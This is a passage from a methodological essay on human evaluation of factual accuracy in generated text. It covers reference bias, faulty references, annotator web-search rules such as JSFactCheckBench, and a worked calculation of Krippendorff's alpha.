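The hired doctor rated between 34 and 54 of each system's 100 summaries above 3 for factuality, but a more lenient doctor would have rated more of them above 3. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how accurate any of them was.

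The most common disagreement was over an omission. Some published conclusions described a lack of reliable evidence but included a hint that a few small or weak trials favoured the treatment. If the generated summary mentioned only the lack of evidence, one doctor could judge that it fully agreed with the main point, while another could deduct marks for the missing hint. The instructions did not specify how many marks to deduct for this. The researcher reread the cases where the two marks differed by at least two points and found most of the differences reasonable, but this is weak reassurance because the researcher had given one of the two marks in every case.

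Wallace and colleagues suggested tying each mark to a particular level of disagreement, and asking separately about the direction of a finding and the strength of the evidence. In their example, a published conclusion said that inhaled antibiotics probably improve lung function in people with cystic fibrosis, and the generated summary called the antibiotics effective against a lung infection. Both are favourable, so asking only about direction would not reveal that the summary is more certain. The summary also concerns a different outcome. Measuring precision and recall separately, as the 2026 health study did, also avoids a single overall mark.

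### Does seeing a reference bias the rater?

An annotator might also rate a text higher because it resembles the reference, or lower because it words the same facts differently. Machine translation researchers, who have tested this effect most directly, call it reference bias.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 25 volunteers rate the same 100 machine translations of sentences from Chinese news. Each sentence also had four English translations by professional teams. Twenty volunteers worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different professional translation as the reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The other five volunteers could read Chinese and saw the original sentence instead of a reference.

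One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". The group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average, while the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0. Across all 100 sentences, the groups' average ratings ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Pairs of annotators with the same reference agreed slightly more (kappa 0.197) than pairs with different references (0.163). Fomicheva and Specia reported that the difference was statistically significant and concluded that the reference strongly biased annotators. They had deliberately chosen sentences where the machine translation resembled some references much more than others, so any bias should have been larger than in ordinary use.

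Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original margins of error came from redrawing the data many times and measuring how much the average kappa varied. Several mistakes, such as redrawing pairs of annotators without replacement, made these margins too narrow. When Ma and colleagues corrected the mistakes, the margins for the two kappas overlapped, so the difference could have been due to chance.

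They also argued that the gap of 0.76 between the highest and lowest group averages showed nothing, because individuals who used the same reference differed by up to 0.97. I find this less convincing because each group average covers five people, and averages vary less than individuals do. A rough calculation from the ranges that Ma and colleagues give suggests that chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest averages of four such groups. The choice of reference may well have changed how strictly people marked, unless stricter people happened to be in the same group.

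But the group averages don't suggest that annotators were rewarding similar wording. Fomicheva and Specia calculated BLEU, an automatic score for shared words and phrases, against each reference. BLEU was lowest for the fourth reference, but the annotators who used that reference gave the highest ratings. Some references may have been freer or less accurate translations, which would have made it harder to see what the machine had got right.

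In a better test, Ma and colleagues then had professional translators correct each of the 100 machine translations, using the Chinese source but no reference. The corrected version differed from the machine translation only where a translator had seen something to fix, so a good translation could not lose marks for unusual wording. Crowdworkers rated each machine translation beside an ordinary reference and beside the corrected version, and each score was the average of at least 15 ratings. If reference bias were strong, many translations would score well beside one and badly beside the other.

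Very few did, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885. A repeat with 70 translations from English to Spanish gave 0.854. BLEU, which depends heavily on wording, correlated with the scores from the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. People are evidently much better than a word-matching program at recognizing the same meaning in different words. The experiment can't rule out a small bias. It also can't rule out one that shifts every score equally, because Ma and colleagues standardized the scores before comparing them.

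I would trust this result for single sentences but not for long answers. Two translators of one sentence must convey nearly the same content, so their versions differ mainly in wording. Two experts who each write a page in answer to the same question also differ in which facts they include, so even an annotator who is good at recognizing paraphrases has to decide how to treat facts that appear in only one answer.

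*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways for crowdworkers to evaluate summaries, using summaries of 100 news articles generated by 12 systems. In three of the methods, crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5. In the fourth, the researchers split each reference summary into short facts, and crowdworkers marked which facts appeared in the generated summary. The study measured whether summaries contained the important information, not whether they were true, but its comparison of methods is relevant to any rating against a reference.

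| What crowdworkers did | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation of systems' scores with summary length |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the summary alone | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Rated it against the article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Rated it against the reference summary | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Looked for each fact from the reference summary | 0.75 | −0.30 |

The alpha for the last method comes from a larger set of summaries. The correlation between that method's scores and length uses scores that already penalize long summaries.

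The systems' scores against the article had a correlation of −0.247 with their scores against the reference. With only 12 systems, that can't be distinguished from zero, but two methods meant to measure the same quality should have a strong positive correlation. The scores against the article had a correlation of 0.926 with scores from people who hadn't seen the article. The crowdworkers seem to have scored summaries largely on general appeal, and they liked long ones.

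Using a reference reduced the influence of this preference, but it also made the reference the ideal. In a further test with four systems, crowdworkers who judged the summaries against the article rated the references 2.94, lower than any of the systems. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came first with 3.76. When the crowdworkers compared the systems' summaries with the references, GPT-3 came last. Ranking systems by reference can therefore measure how well they imitate one style of summary, in this case a short one.

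Experts may depend less on the reference than language models do. After a senior physician reviewed 74 inconsistent judgements in the Polish exam study, the researchers concluded that the medical experts tended to focus on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically. Language models doing the same job relied more on overlap with the reference answer.

### When the reference is wrong

In Ma and colleagues' experiment with Chinese, one translation scored well when judged against the corrected version but badly against the ordinary reference. The ordinary reference contained a mistake, and the crowdworkers followed their instructions and marked down a good translation for not repeating it.

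Such mistakes may not be as rare as Ma and colleagues expected. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined evaluations from the Conference on Machine Translation in which annotators had marked errors in the human reference as well as in the machine translations. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one error, depending on the languages and the year. Many of these errors may be minor, since the annotators also marked faults of style. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference still ranked first for five of six language pairs, but in 2024 a machine translation ranked first for all three.

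Ratings against a reference can't show this change, because the reference is the standard and isn't scored itself. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) explains that organisers who wanted to compare people with machines using such ratings had to obtain a second human translation and rate that.

The same problem occurs when leading specialists write the references. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When Chandra and colleagues took these back to the experts, the experts' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors in all but one case. After the experts corrected them, Astra's score was 49 out of 50. The answers were mostly single numbers or short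 lists of numbers, which are much easier to recheck than a long report.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts. The grading had rejected a model's answer on 98 questions. According to the audit, 86 of these rejections were due to errors in the test, four to the grader and eight to the model.

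Wrong references matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of the references are wrong, and a model never makes the same mistake as the reference. If the model is right half the time, 550 of every 1,000 answers will be rejected, and 50 of those will actually be correct. If it is right 98% of the time, only 118 will be rejected, but 98 of those, or about five in six, will be correct.

Rechecking only the rejected answers introduces a new bias, because removing questions that a model failed can only raise its score. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics questions rose from 47% to 79% after the audit removed 86 faulty questions. Many of these corrections were surely deserved, but a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference is accepted, so finding such errors requires rechecking a sample of the accepted answers too.

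Long references can contain more errors than numerical ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations they described. The notes come from two collections that researchers use as references when testing programs that write medical notes. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the averages for the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Some discrepancies might be harmless, for example if a doctor wrote down something seen but never mentioned aloud. Even so, a generated note that followed the transcript exactly would have lost marks against most of these references.

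One safeguard is to show annotators the source material as well. Kim and colleagues planted errors in reference translations, then showed native speakers the original sentence and asked them to choose between the clean and altered versions. The speakers chose the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones, and reading the source takes up most of the time the reference was supposed to save.

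### Using a reference to measure omissions

References are more clearly useful for measuring recall, because someone has to decide what a good answer should include before anyone can say what is missing. Annotators can check whether each claim in the reference appears in the generated text, and they tend to agree. In *LongRecall* (2025), people judged whether facts from a reference matched facts from a generated answer, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.83 on one set of questions and 0.85 on another.

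Deciding which facts belong on the list is the hard part. In their work on VERIFACT, described earlier, Liu and colleagues also built a set of 1,096 prompts with reference facts. They took 447 questions from Reddit forums where moderators expect answers based on evidence, such as r/askscience. Each question had at least two answers of 70 words or more with over 35 upvotes each, and a program split these answers into reference facts. The other 649 prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots and had no human answers, so four language models answered them, and the researchers kept the claims that an automatic check against Google results found to be supported. They measured a new response's recall as the share of reference facts it covered.

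Measuring recall against reference facts catches answers that are accurate but unhelpful. For example, Llama 3.1-70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States. It replied that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no federally mandated one. Every claim was judged correct, so precision was 100%, but the response gave no reason. Recall was 34% because the reference facts included explanations, such as concerns about discrimination, that the response left out.

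The recall figures depend heavily on who wrote the reference answers. The models in this table date from 2024.

| Model | Precision, chatbot prompts | Recall against models' answers | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall against people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 77% | 81% | 17% |
| Mistral-123B | 85% | 67% | 78% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68% | 54% | 55% | 13% |

GPT-4o had an unfair advantage on the chatbot prompts because it was one of the four models that supplied the reference facts. That can't be the main reason for the gap, since Mistral supplied none and its recall also fell from 67% to 17%. Liu and colleagues think people's answers vary much more than models' answers. The questions also differed, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the references and how much to the subject.

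GPT-4o's recall of 17% is the share of the reference facts it included, not the share of what a reader needed. A reference set made from several Reddit answers can include every contributor's asides and examples, many of which a sensible response would leave out. The set can also lack important facts that no contributor mentioned, and a response gets no credit for including those. Recall against a pooled set is better for comparing models on the same questions than for judging whether an answer is complete.

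It also rewards length, since a longer text has more chances to mention each fact. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues dealt with this by reducing the score of any summary longer than its reference:

adjusted score = recall × exp(min(0, (1 − *s*/*r*) ÷ *α*))

Here *s* and *r* are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and *α* (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) sets how severe the penalty is. A summary keeps its full score if it is no longer than the reference. The researchers chose *α* so that adjusted scores did not rise with length. Before the adjustment, the system GSum scored 44.5% and the system BRIO scored 44.0%. Afterwards, BRIO led 37.2% to 34.9% because its summaries were about eight words shorter. The penalty assumes that the reference has the ideal length, which is reasonable for a news summary with a set word limit but harder to defend for an open-ended question.

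For long research reports, some studies rely on an expert's expectations instead of a written reference. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts, nearly all computer scientists, to rate on a five-point scale whether a report covered every aspect they expected in the answer. The experts' agreement was 55% when they ranked whole reports by overall preference, but that is a different task, so the figure is weak evidence of how consistently they judged coverage. An expert can recognize a good point that nobody thought to put on a list. But two experts may expect different things, and without a written list, nobody else can check whether a low mark reflects a gap in the report or an unusual expectation.

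## Allowing or forbidding web search

Annotators who can search the web can often settle claims that the reference leaves out, such as the length of Ilse Varga's bridge. But two annotators may read different pages, in which case their labels depend on what each found as well as how each judged it.

### Four rules

Researchers can give annotators one of four rules about evidence, and the label "supported" means something different under each.

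| Rule | What annotators may read | What "supported" means |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only the material shown | A document or passages that the researchers chose | This material supports the claim |
| Search if unsure | Anything, when they doubt their own knowledge | The annotator already believed the claim or found support for it |
| Choose from a fixed set of pages | Several candidate pages, the same for everyone | At least one of these pages supports the claim |
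| Search freely | Any page they can find | This annotator found support on that day |

Forbidding web search suits judgments of faithfulness, where annotators check a text only against the material they are shown. Researchers also use this rule to test whether a program reads evidence correctly. For example, annotators in the human audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* could not search or use their own knowledge. These labels don't establish whether a claim is true, because the material may not include the page that would settle it.

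Encouraging annotators to search online when they are unsure saves time, since they don't look up what they already know. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* to evaluate a system that checks facts while it writes. Six annotators saw one sentence at a time, along with the full response and the prompt, and labelled it factual, nonfactual or "unable to decide", which was meant for sentences that made no claim. The researchers collected 120 labels to compare with an automatic metric and left out the 25 marked "unable to decide".

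The written instructions from Chen and colleagues told annotators to count a sentence as factual only if they could find sources for every claim in it, but also said that they "may" use Google. One annotator could take this as a duty to look everything up, while another could rely on memory for familiar facts. Chen and colleagues don't report how often annotators searched, so readers can't tell how many "factual" labels were based on a source.

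The rule also depends on people knowing when they are likely to be wrong. In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items as true or false. Some could press a button to reveal the correct verdict on up to nine items. They used it on about 40% of the items and were right 72% of the time, compared with about 54% for people without the button.

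That improvement is no larger than random checking would have produced. Someone who checks 40% of the items at random, accepts every verdict and gets 54% of the rest right will also score 72%. The participants therefore seem to have been little better than chance at choosing which items to check. They used the button less on items that were familiar or seemed easy, and a bonus for each correct answer didn't make them use it more. Professional fact-checkers may have better habits, but a real search takes much more effort than pressing a button.

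### JSFactCheckBench

The third rule lets researchers control the evidence without choosing the deciding passage themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* used this rule to build JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set released in October 2026. Its 85 questions come from misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. One is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The researchers collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models, and a program divided the 170 answers into claims. Removing duplicates and garbled claims left 1,913.

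They prepared the evidence and labelled each claim as follows:

1. A language model wrote one search query for the claim, and the researchers collected the top 30 Google results.
2. They kept only pages from an approved list of 1,397 domains, dropped PDF files, and gave the annotators up to ten pages.
3. Three professional annotators worked separately. Each read the question, the full answer and the pages in the order given, and stopped as soon as a judgement was possible.
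4. Each annotator labelled the claim as of a stated reference time. This was the date on which the researchers had collected the evidence, unless the claim gave its own date.

The approved list covers major news organisations and web domains that Japan's registry issues only to verified organisations, such as government bodies and universities. After a pilot in which annotators needed sources that these didn't cover, the researchers added companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. They left out blogs because it is often unclear who is responsible for the content.

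They also excluded two fact-checking sites, whose articles might contain the verdict on a claim. This makes sense for a collection meant to test fact-checking programs, which could otherwise copy the answer. A study that only measures how much of a text is true has less reason to exclude them, since a good fact-check may be the best evidence available.

The annotators found support for 929 claims (48.6%) and evidence against 250 (13.1%). Another 175 (9.1%) were opinions or other unverifiable statements. The annotators didn't have enough information to judge the remaining 559 (29.2%), although they had an average of 9.4 pages per claim and only two claims had none.

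The pages given to annotators are a more likely cause of the 29.2% of claims left unsettled than one careless annotator. Any "supported" or "refuted" label took precedence, so a claim normally stayed unsettled only if none of the three annotators found an answer. Each set of pages came from a single query written by a small model from 2024, and the approved list then removed some of the results. A second query or an unrestricted search might have settled many of these claims, but the study didn't test this.

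Any score calculated from the labels depends heavily on how the 559 unsettled claims are counted. If they count as failures, factual precision is 53% (929 of the 1,738 claims that could be true or false). If they are excluded, it is 79%. Going by the labels alone, precision could be anywhere from 53% to 86%, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true.

The labels cost about $7.50 per claim, or $2.50 for each annotator's judgement, which took three minutes on average. A single judgement cost roughly 20 times as much as in Min and colleagues' study. Their annotators could check dozens of claims about one person against the same few Wikipedia pages, whereas these annotators had up to ten new pages for every claim. At this rate, checking a biography with 40 claims would cost $300.

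### How much the evidence source changes the score

A cheaper option is to rely on Wikipedia, but the evidence is mixed on whether its coverage is good enough. Min and colleagues checked 30 claims unsupported by Wikipedia against other sources and found that three were true. Because the sample is small, the share of such claims that are true could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. It may be lower for famous people, whom Wikipedia covers better.

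Even so, the effect on ChatGPT's overall score would be modest. Annotators had marked about a third of its claims "not supported". If a tenth of those were true, its precision would rise from 58% to between 61% and 62%. If the share were at the top of the plausible range, its precision would rise to about 67%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found a much larger effect. The researchers used a program to check claims from biographies written by six versions of a language model, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and nearly all the claims it supported also had support on the web. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 percentage points for the versions that wrote full biographies. The precision of the original model, which had no extra training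 for factuality, fell from 35% to 14%.

That model made about 28 claims per biography, and roughly 22 of them lacked support in Wikipedia. The program found web support for about seven of those 22, or nearly a third, compared with a tenth in Min and colleagues' check. Part of the difference probably arises because the program searched only the subject's own Wikipedia article, in passages of 25 words, so it would miss a fact on another page or one spread over several sentences. Some of the claims with web support may also be false. The 20-point drop therefore probably overstates how much support a careful person would miss by using only Wikipedia.

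The evidence source also changed the ranking. Two of the five training methods scored below the original model when the program used the web but above it when the program used Wikipedia, and one of those leads was statistically significant. Researchers using only one source could have concluded either that those methods helped or that they didn't, depending on the source.

Some claims in Wikipedia have no support that a reader can check. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare 1,485 articles about people with the sources they cite. About 27% of the claims examined in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited. These claims may still be true, because many articles also rely on books and paywalled publications. The labels are also uncertain, since human annotators in a pilot agreed only moderately on how well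 the sources supported each claim. But an annotator who accepts a claim because it appears in Wikipedia is often relying on a source that neither the annotator nor the reader has seen.

### What a search can miss

A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a claim is false, but it is stronger evidence against the claim if the source would normally mention the fact. Min and colleagues describe a generated biography that listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. This is fairly good evidence against the claim, because such pages usually list notable roles and cast members. Another biography said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. His page doesn't mention this either, but encyclopedias leave out many people's donations. Annotators marked both claims "not supported".

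Claims that something has not happened need the opposite treatment. One claim in JSFactCheckBench was that Japan's weather agency had not announced extreme heat starting in April 2024. No page is likely to report the absence of an announcement, so annotators were instructed to label such a claim "supported" if none of the pages mentioned one. This is sensible, but it means that a few "supported" labels are based only on a lack of contrary evidence.

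The answer an annotator finds can also depend on when they search. In JSFactCheckBench, 39 of the 85 questions (46%) have answers that could change over time, 21 of them within a year. One question is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. If one annotator searches in March and another in June, they could give different answers and both be right. Judging all answers as of a stated reference time prevents this, but none of the 14 other test sets compared with JSFactCheckBench gives a reference time for its human labels.

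The choice of date can also affect the verdict on the model. The answers in JSFactCheckBench came from models released in 2023 and 2024, while the evidence for the published examples dates from February 2026. A claim that was true when the model was trained could therefore be false by the reference time. Marking it false is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether a reader would be misled in 2026, but less fair if the aim is to measure how often the model invents things.

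Several web pages may repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is good evidence only if they got the information independently. A biography generated by Perplexity AI contained the claim that the film *Kick* had won Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. Wikipedia's text included the same claim and cited a news article that didn't support it, while a table on Wikipedia listed only one award. An annotator who searched for the sentence could have found the text that Perplexity AI had copied and taken it as confirmation. Similarly, if a website publishes a model's output, an annotator may later find the model's error there and take it as confirmation.

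Annotators are more likely to confuse people with the same name, such as the two Dick Hanleys, when they search the open web, where pages don't always make clear whom they are about. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* instructed its audit annotators to treat evidence about a namesake as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim, which helps only if they notice that the evidence is about someone else. Restricting annotators to the subject's Wikipedia article largely avoids the problem, but they then miss true facts that appear elsewhere.

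Specialist evidence is often behind a paywall or deep in a long document. JSFactCheckBench's annotators did not use pages that required a login or payment, and the benchmark excluded PDFs because reading dozens of pages would have cost too much. Medicine and health was the largest topic, with 24 of the 85 questions, and much of the best medical evidence comes in these forms. Annotators also recorded only one page per claim, which makes it hard to support a claim that depends on evidence from two pages.

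Even within a single document, the evidence for a claim may be spread out. When a claim in Walden and colleagues' data needed several sentences from a cited source, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average. If a claim describes what ten clinical trials show together, an annotator may not find a sentence to quote in any of the ten papers.

Annotators stop reading once they think they have the answer. If the second page supports a claim and the seventh contradicts it, someone who reads in order and stops early will miss the contradiction. All three of JSFactCheckBench's annotators had the pages in the same order, so they could all make this mistake, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right. Giving each annotator a different order would expose such mistakes as disagreements.

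Annotators can also stop searching too soon when the evidence is missing from the most obvious page. Min and colleagues examined 30 Perplexity AI claims that annotators had marked "not supported" and found that three of the labels were mistakes. One of the mislabeled claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The evidence is on the newspaper's Wikipedia page, not on his.

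### Can searching make people believe false claims?

Letting annotators search the web freely is useful only if people judge claims better after searching than before. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, using Americans and popular news articles, some of them false or misleading. In the first of five experiments, they gave 3,006 people three articles each within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging the articles. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

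Encouraging people to search the web raised the share of false articles they rated true by 5.7 percentage points, a 19% increase on a rate of about 30%. The other experiments had similar results.

| Experiment | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 |
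| 3. As in 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, required to use Google | +10.7 | +15 |

The changes for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. In experiments 2 to 4, people rated the same article twice, so some may have changed their answers because the researchers asked again. Experiments 1 and 5 don't have this problem, and both found that searching increased belief in false articles. The size of that increase is less certain, since these experiments used only 13 and 17 false articles.

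Experiment 5 also suggests why belief increased. A browser extension recorded the Google results people saw, and NewsGuard, a rating service, supplied reliability scores for news sites. The increase appeared among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign search results at random, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of this.

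The wording of the query also affected the results. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches about it that used the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Low-quality outlets often reuse each other's stories, so a distinctive phrase can lead to other copies of the same claim.

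Other experiments are more favourable to search. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated the credibility of false videos before and after searching online, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024), researchers placed false results above accurate ones, and only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked on it. People may be good at spotting a false page beside accurate ones but worse when most pages repeat the same story, as can happen with a new or obscure topic.

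A popular false news story often has many copies online, but a wrong date that a model has just invented may appear nowhere else. Someone who searches for where Varga studied is more likely to find the correct city or nothing than several websites that repeat "Vienna". Annotators may also have more training than the public, and they usually check one specific claim instead of a whole article. For ordinary biographies, I expect searching to do less harm than it did in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, though they didn't test generated text.

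The resemblance is closer when a model repeats a rumour or common misconception it learned from the web. JSFactCheckBench's questions are likely to prompt such answers, which is a good reason for its approved list. The lesson about queries also applies to annotators in general, because pasting a claim into a search engine is much like pasting a headline. Searching for "where did Ilse Varga study" is safer than searching for "Ilse Varga studied in Vienna".

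Searching could improve the labels overall while causing annotators to miss more false claims. Suppose that 80 of a text's 100 claims are true and that searching has the same effects as in experiment 1. Annotators would correctly accept about 5.8 more true claims and wrongly accept about 1.1 more false ones, so the text would also appear more accurate than it would without searching. A study of how well annotators search should therefore report their accuracy on true and false claims separately.

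### Same evidence or wider coverage

The main argument for forbidding search is that all annotators then judge the same evidence. If two of them disagree, they must have read the evidence or the instructions differently, and researchers can try to fix that. With free search, they may have disagreed because they found different pages. Forbidding search also lets another team repeat the labelling later, if someone has saved the pages. JSFactCheckBench only partly meets this condition, because its public release contains web addresses and the quoted passages but not the full pages.

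Having to search for evidence can make claims harder for language models to judge. JSFactCheckBench gave six models the passage that annotators had quoted, and the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 out of 1 at reproducing the human labels. When the models had to find the evidence among up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. People may do better than these models did, but they also have to choose between pages before they can judge a claim.

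Allowing search lets annotators look for evidence that a fixed set lacks. If the right page is missing from the set, three annotators can all agree that there isn't enough information, and adding a fourth won't help. Coverage matters most for obscure subjects and for long research reports, whose claims may come from dozens of sources.

Like annotators' mistakes, missing evidence can change the ranking of models if it affects them unequally. If annotators can check claims only against Wikipedia, a model that includes less familiar facts will lose more from this limit than one that keeps to what Wikipedia covers.

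A study could combine the two approaches by starting with fixed pages and then letting annotators search the web freely to check a random sample of the unsettled claims. For JSFactCheckBench, a sample of 100 would be enough to estimate the share of true claims among the 559 unsettled ones to within about 10 percentage points, if the search settled every claim in the sample. That would narrow the range of possible values for overall precision from 33 points to about six. Checking the sample would cost $750 at the original price per claim, though an unrestricted search would probably take longer.

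## How Krippendorff's alpha is calculated

Researchers need to know how closely annotators' labels agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of claims to which two annotators give the same label.

Annotators who ignored the claims would still agree sometimes. Two people who tossed coins to choose between "supported" and "unsupported" would agree on about half the claims, and two who chose at random among three labels would agree on about a third. An agreement of 60% is therefore 10 points better than chance with two labels and 27 points better with three. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, conclude that percentages from different studies aren't comparable without a correction for chance. The correction also depends on how often annotators use each label.

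Krippendorff's alpha makes this correction by comparing two amounts of disagreement. The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which people sort material such as newspaper articles and broadcasts into categories.

alpha = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average difference between two labels for the same claim. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, the average difference between two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study. Alpha is 1 if annotators never disagree, and 0 if two labels for the same claim differ as much as two random ones. It falls below 0 if they differ more, either by chance in a small sample or because the annotators disagree systematically, for example if one of them has confused two labels.

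### A calculation by hand

Suppose two annotators label 100 claims. They both label 45 claims "supported" and another 45 "unsupported". They disagree on the other 10, with each annotator labeling five of them "supported" and five "unsupported".

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) begins by counting pairs of labels in a table called a coincidence matrix. Each pair is counted twice, once in each order, because alpha ignores which annotator chose which label. The 45 claims that both annotators labeled supported therefore add 90 to the first cell.

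| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two disagreements come from this table:

Dₒ = Σ(*o* × *d*) ÷ *n*

Dₑ = Σ(*a* × *b* × *d*) ÷ (*n* × (*n* − 1))

The symbol Σ means to add up the results for all the cells. For each cell, *o* is the number in it, *a* and *b* are the totals for its row and column, and *d* is the distance between the two labels. Here *d* is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ. The total number of labels, *n*, is 200.

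Dₒ = (10 + 10) ÷ 200 = 0.10

Dₑ = 2 × 100 × 100 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.503

alpha = 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.503 = 0.80

The 199 appears because a label can't form a pair with itself. Whichever label is drawn from the pool first, 199 remain, and 100 of those differ from it.

The annotators disagreed about a fifth as often as random pairs of labels would, so alpha is 0.80. They agreed on 90% of the claims, not 80%, and alpha doesn't measure how many of their labels are correct.

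### When some disagreements are worse than others

If annotators rate whole summaries from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5. Alpha can allow for this through the distance *d*, which depends on the kind of label.

| Kind of label | Example | Distance between two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (no order) | Supported, contradicted, not addressed | 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ |
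| Ordinal (ranked) | Poor, fair, good | The square of the number of labels from one rank to the other, counting half of those at each end |
| Interval (equal steps) | Number of errors in a text | The square of the numerical difference |

Two small hypothetical studies each have two annotators who mark ten summaries from 1 to 5. In each study, the annotators use every mark four times in total and disagree on two summaries. Both disagreements are between 4 and 5 in the first study, and between 1 and 5 in the second. The expected disagreement is the same in both studies, 0.84 with the nominal distance and 4.21 with the interval distance.

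| Disagreements | Nominal Dₒ | Nominal alpha | Interval Dₒ | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two between 4 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Two between 1 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.24 |

Nominal alpha does not distinguish between the two studies, but interval alpha separates them sharply because it squares the difference between ratings. A gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one, so a few extreme disagreements can dominate the result.

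Interval alpha treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Ordinal alpha instead measures the distance between two ranks by how many labels lie between them. If annotators gave 40 fours, 40 fives, two ones and two twos, the gap between 4 and 5 would be 40 before squaring, while the gap between 1 and 2 would be only 2. When most texts get high marks, a disagreement between "good" and "very good" therefore counts for far more than one between "bad" and "very bad". *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) lists a different ordinal distance that treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, so a study should say which formula its software uses.

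The choice of distance can change alpha a great deal. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people read newspaper articles about an election and rated how likely each made the challenger's victory seem, from 0 to 3. Alpha was 0.48 with the nominal distance and 0.76 with the ordinal one, because most disagreements were between ratings only one step apart. Researchers should therefore choose the distance based on what the labels mean, before they see which one gives the highest alpha.

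Researchers can also define their own distances. In an example with three categories, Artstein and Poesio place one halfway between the other two, which raises alpha only from 0.80 to 0.82. A factuality study could do the same with "not addressed", on the grounds that confusing it with "supported" is a smaller mistake than confusing "supported" with "contradicted". Artstein and Poesio warn that when no distance is the natural one, different choices give different alphas for the same labels, which makes the values hard to interpret.

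Alpha depends on the unit being compared as well as on the distance. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had three researchers mark errors in texts that language models had written from tables and other data. Nominal alpha was 0.37 for the labels on individual words or parts of words, where annotators often chose slightly different stretches of text for the same error. Interval alpha was 0.58 for the number of errors in each text and 0.90 for each system's average. The 0.90 supports the ranking of the systems, but it does not show that the annotators found the same errors.

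### More annotators and missing labels

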